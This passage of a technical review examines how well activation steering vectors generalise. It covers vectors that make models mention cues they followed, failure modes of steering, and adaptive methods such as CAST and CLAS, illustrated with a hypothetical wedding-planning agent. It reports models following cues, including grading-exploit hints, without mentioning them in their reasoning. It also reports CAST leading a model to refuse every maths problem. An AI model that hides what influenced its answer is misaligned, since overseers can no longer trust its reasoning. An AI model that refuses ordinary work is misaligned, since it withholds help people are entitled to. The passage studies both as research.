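Written reasoning helps people oversee a model only if it mentions what influenced the answer. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied transfer more directly in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, using vectors they built to make models mention such influences. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. The cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a hint about how to exploit the grading, or an insider tip obtained unethically. A judge model checked whether the reasoning mentioned the cue.

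Each main vector was the average activation for reasoning that mentioned the cue minus the average for reasoning that didn't. The researchers added these vectors at every generated token. Only the largest model, Gemma-3 12B, responded reliably. The table shows its results for the professor cue when each vector was used on the dataset it came from. "Hidden use" is the share of answers following the cue whose reasoning doesn't mention it.

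| Dataset | Change in how often the model mentions the cue | Hidden use |
|---|---|---|
| BBH, varied reasoning puzzles | +10 points | 33% → 23% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | +6 points | 39% → 37% |
| MMLU, broad knowledge | +26 points | 31% → 5% |

The model followed the cue about as often as before, so the vector did not simply draw more attention to it. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 7 points.

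Nguyen and colleagues then used each vector in the other settings. They tested all combinations of the four cues on GPQA, and all combinations of the three datasets with the professor cue. They compared each transferred vector's effect in the new setting with the local vector's effect there, and with the transferred vector's effect in its original setting.

| Correlation of the transferred effect with | Across cues | Across datasets |
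|---|---|---|
| The local vector's effect where they applied it | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| The same vector's effect where they built it | 0.11 | 0.22 |

A vector's source dataset predicted almost nothing about how well the vector would work. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from BBH and MMLU had no useful effect on their own datasets but increased mentions of the cue on GPQA.

The high correlations are partly an artefact, because the transferred and local vectors were tested on the same questions and compared with the same unsteered answers. When the researchers used separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 across cues and 0.75 across datasets. But smaller samples add noise, and after a correction for it, both results were consistent with a perfect correlation, though the estimate for cues was imprecise. Nguyen and colleagues also chose a separate layer for each setting, which may explain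 some of the differences between datasets.

Vectors could have similar effects without sharing a direction. In Gemma-3 12B, the BBH vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the MMLU vector, yet it also worked on MMLU. Vectors fitted by gradient descent were nearly perpendicular to those computed from averages and worked about as well.

A vector built in one situation can work in others, which is encouraging. But if an agent doesn't respond to a goal vector in some situation, better contrast pairs from familiar situations may not help. The developer would have to test the vector in that situation to discover the failure, so they can't discover it in advance if they didn't foresee the situation.

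### Four causes of failure

A vector can capture a surface feature of its training examples instead of the intended concept. For example, if a question about impatience offers $10 now or $100 in a week, the impatient answer is also the one with the smaller sum. A vector built from many such questions might represent impatience or a preference for smaller sums. An experimenter could check by offering the larger sum sooner, or by swapping the answer letters. In the examples used to build a goal vector, the goal and its usual signs occur together, so a vector that represents only the signs can work until the two no longer match, as when the wedding agent's venue cancels. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that balancing known features doesn't fully solve the problem, and no one can list the misleading features of an unforeseen situation.

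Some behaviours have no single direction in the model's activations. Tan and colleagues suggest that an unsteerable behaviour may combine several behaviours that the model represents separately. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the lengths of the activation differences, relative to their average length, varied about as much for steerable behaviours as for unsteerable ones. Disagreement in direction therefore explains unreliable vectors better than a poorly chosen steering strength does. To check for such disagreement, one could split the contrast pairs by situation and compare the vectors from each group. The problem is likely to affect goals more than attributes, because a vector averaged over the ways of pursuing a goal in the training pairs may not work for a new way of pursuing it.

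The **same direction can have a different effect** in a new context. Gilg and colleagues' preference vector made an evil persona's answers more evil but left the assistant's answers harmless. Tan and colleagues' ratio $s_{\text{rel}}$ can reveal a loss of effect, but computing it requires a vector built in the new context. An attribute such as formal tone means much the same in an email as in a report, but a direction associated with saving the wedding might mean "keep looking for a hall" while the agent works for the couple and something else once it has to negotiate with a rival planner.

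Steering can also push activations outside their usual range, where, according to Xu and colleagues, later layers can no longer process them reliably. Developers choose the steering strength using familiar inputs. An unusual situation may produce activations that are already near the edge of that range, so a strength that was safe before becomes too much. The result is then as hard to predict as the effect of a control code that the model never saw in training. If lowering the strength restores sensible behaviour, the push was probably too large, but by then an agent may have sent several emails and lost a booking for the last available hall, which is more serious than a paragraph on the wrong topic.

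### Steering only when it is needed

One response to these problems is to vary a vector's effect by input. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced CAST, a method that compares the model's activations with a condition vector. It adds a behaviour vector, such as one for refusing, only if the similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold. A search over example prompts finds the threshold and the layer. Developers can set separate conditions for, say, adult content and false advertising.

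The condition that triggers steering also has to generalise, and it can fail to. *AlphaSteer* (2025) tested CAST on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K, and accuracy fell to 0% in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the problems had similarity scores in the range that CAST treated as harmful, so the model refused to solve them.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, replaced the switch with a strength that varies from token to token. At each layer, their method, CLAS, computes the strength from the activation $h$ itself:

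$$h \leftarrow h + (c \cdot h + b)\,d$$

The direction $d$ comes from a probe, as in other methods. The researchers learn $c$ and $b$ from ten examples, each a prompt paired with the desired answer, by choosing values that make the steered model more likely to write that answer. If $c$ is zero, the strength at each layer is fixed.

They tested this on eleven tasks, including positive sentiment, translation and step-by-step mathematics. None of the test prompts stated the task. DSAS, another adaptive method, scales the vector by a probe's estimate of whether steering is needed. The table gives average accuracy:

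| Direction | Strength | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a probe | Fixed | 65.1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 51.3 |
| From a probe | DSAS | 67.7 | 76.6 | 75.4 | 49.0 |
| From a probe | CLAS | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 |
| Random | Fixed | 32.0 | 35.6 | 24.7 | 22.9 |
| Random | CLAS | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

CLAS helped most on tasks that require different things at different moments. Averaged over the four models, accuracy rose from 42 to 76 on mathematics and from 43 to 65 on translation, but only from 86 to 87.5 on sentiment. CLAS could also make one part of an answer more positive and another more negative. Pursuing a goal also requires different things at different moments, so these results are the best evidence here that adaptive steering might help with goals.

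In Qwen, CLAS did better with a random direction than fixed steering did with the proper one. Much of the gain must therefore come from the learned rule that sets the strength, which makes the method more like a small amount of fine-tuning than like amplifying a concept. The test prompts came from the same sources as the training examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rule works in new conditions. The formula doesn't limit the strength, so an unusual activation could produce a very large push.

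Other methods vary the vector as well as its strength. *GAPS* (2026) decides at each step which entries of the activation to change. *IDEEA* (2026) groups activations into clusters, pairs clusters that have the behaviour with clusters that lack it, and takes a direction from each pair. For a new input, it can use the direction of the nearest cluster. This addresses behaviours that have no single direction, but the nearest cluster's direction may be wrong for an input unlike any in training.

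The hard part of steering a goal is deciding which situations are relevant to it. A condition that recognises messages about halls would turn steering off when the agent starts to consider marquees, unless it could also work out that marquees serve the same goal. An experimenter could train CLAS on emails about halls, apply it unchanged to the budget spreadsheet, and compare it with steering at a fixed strength, steering in a random direction, and stating the goal in the prompt. If CLAS shifted money towards the wedding as reliably as the prompt did, and the other two steering methods did not, adaptive steering would have transferred a goal to a new situation.
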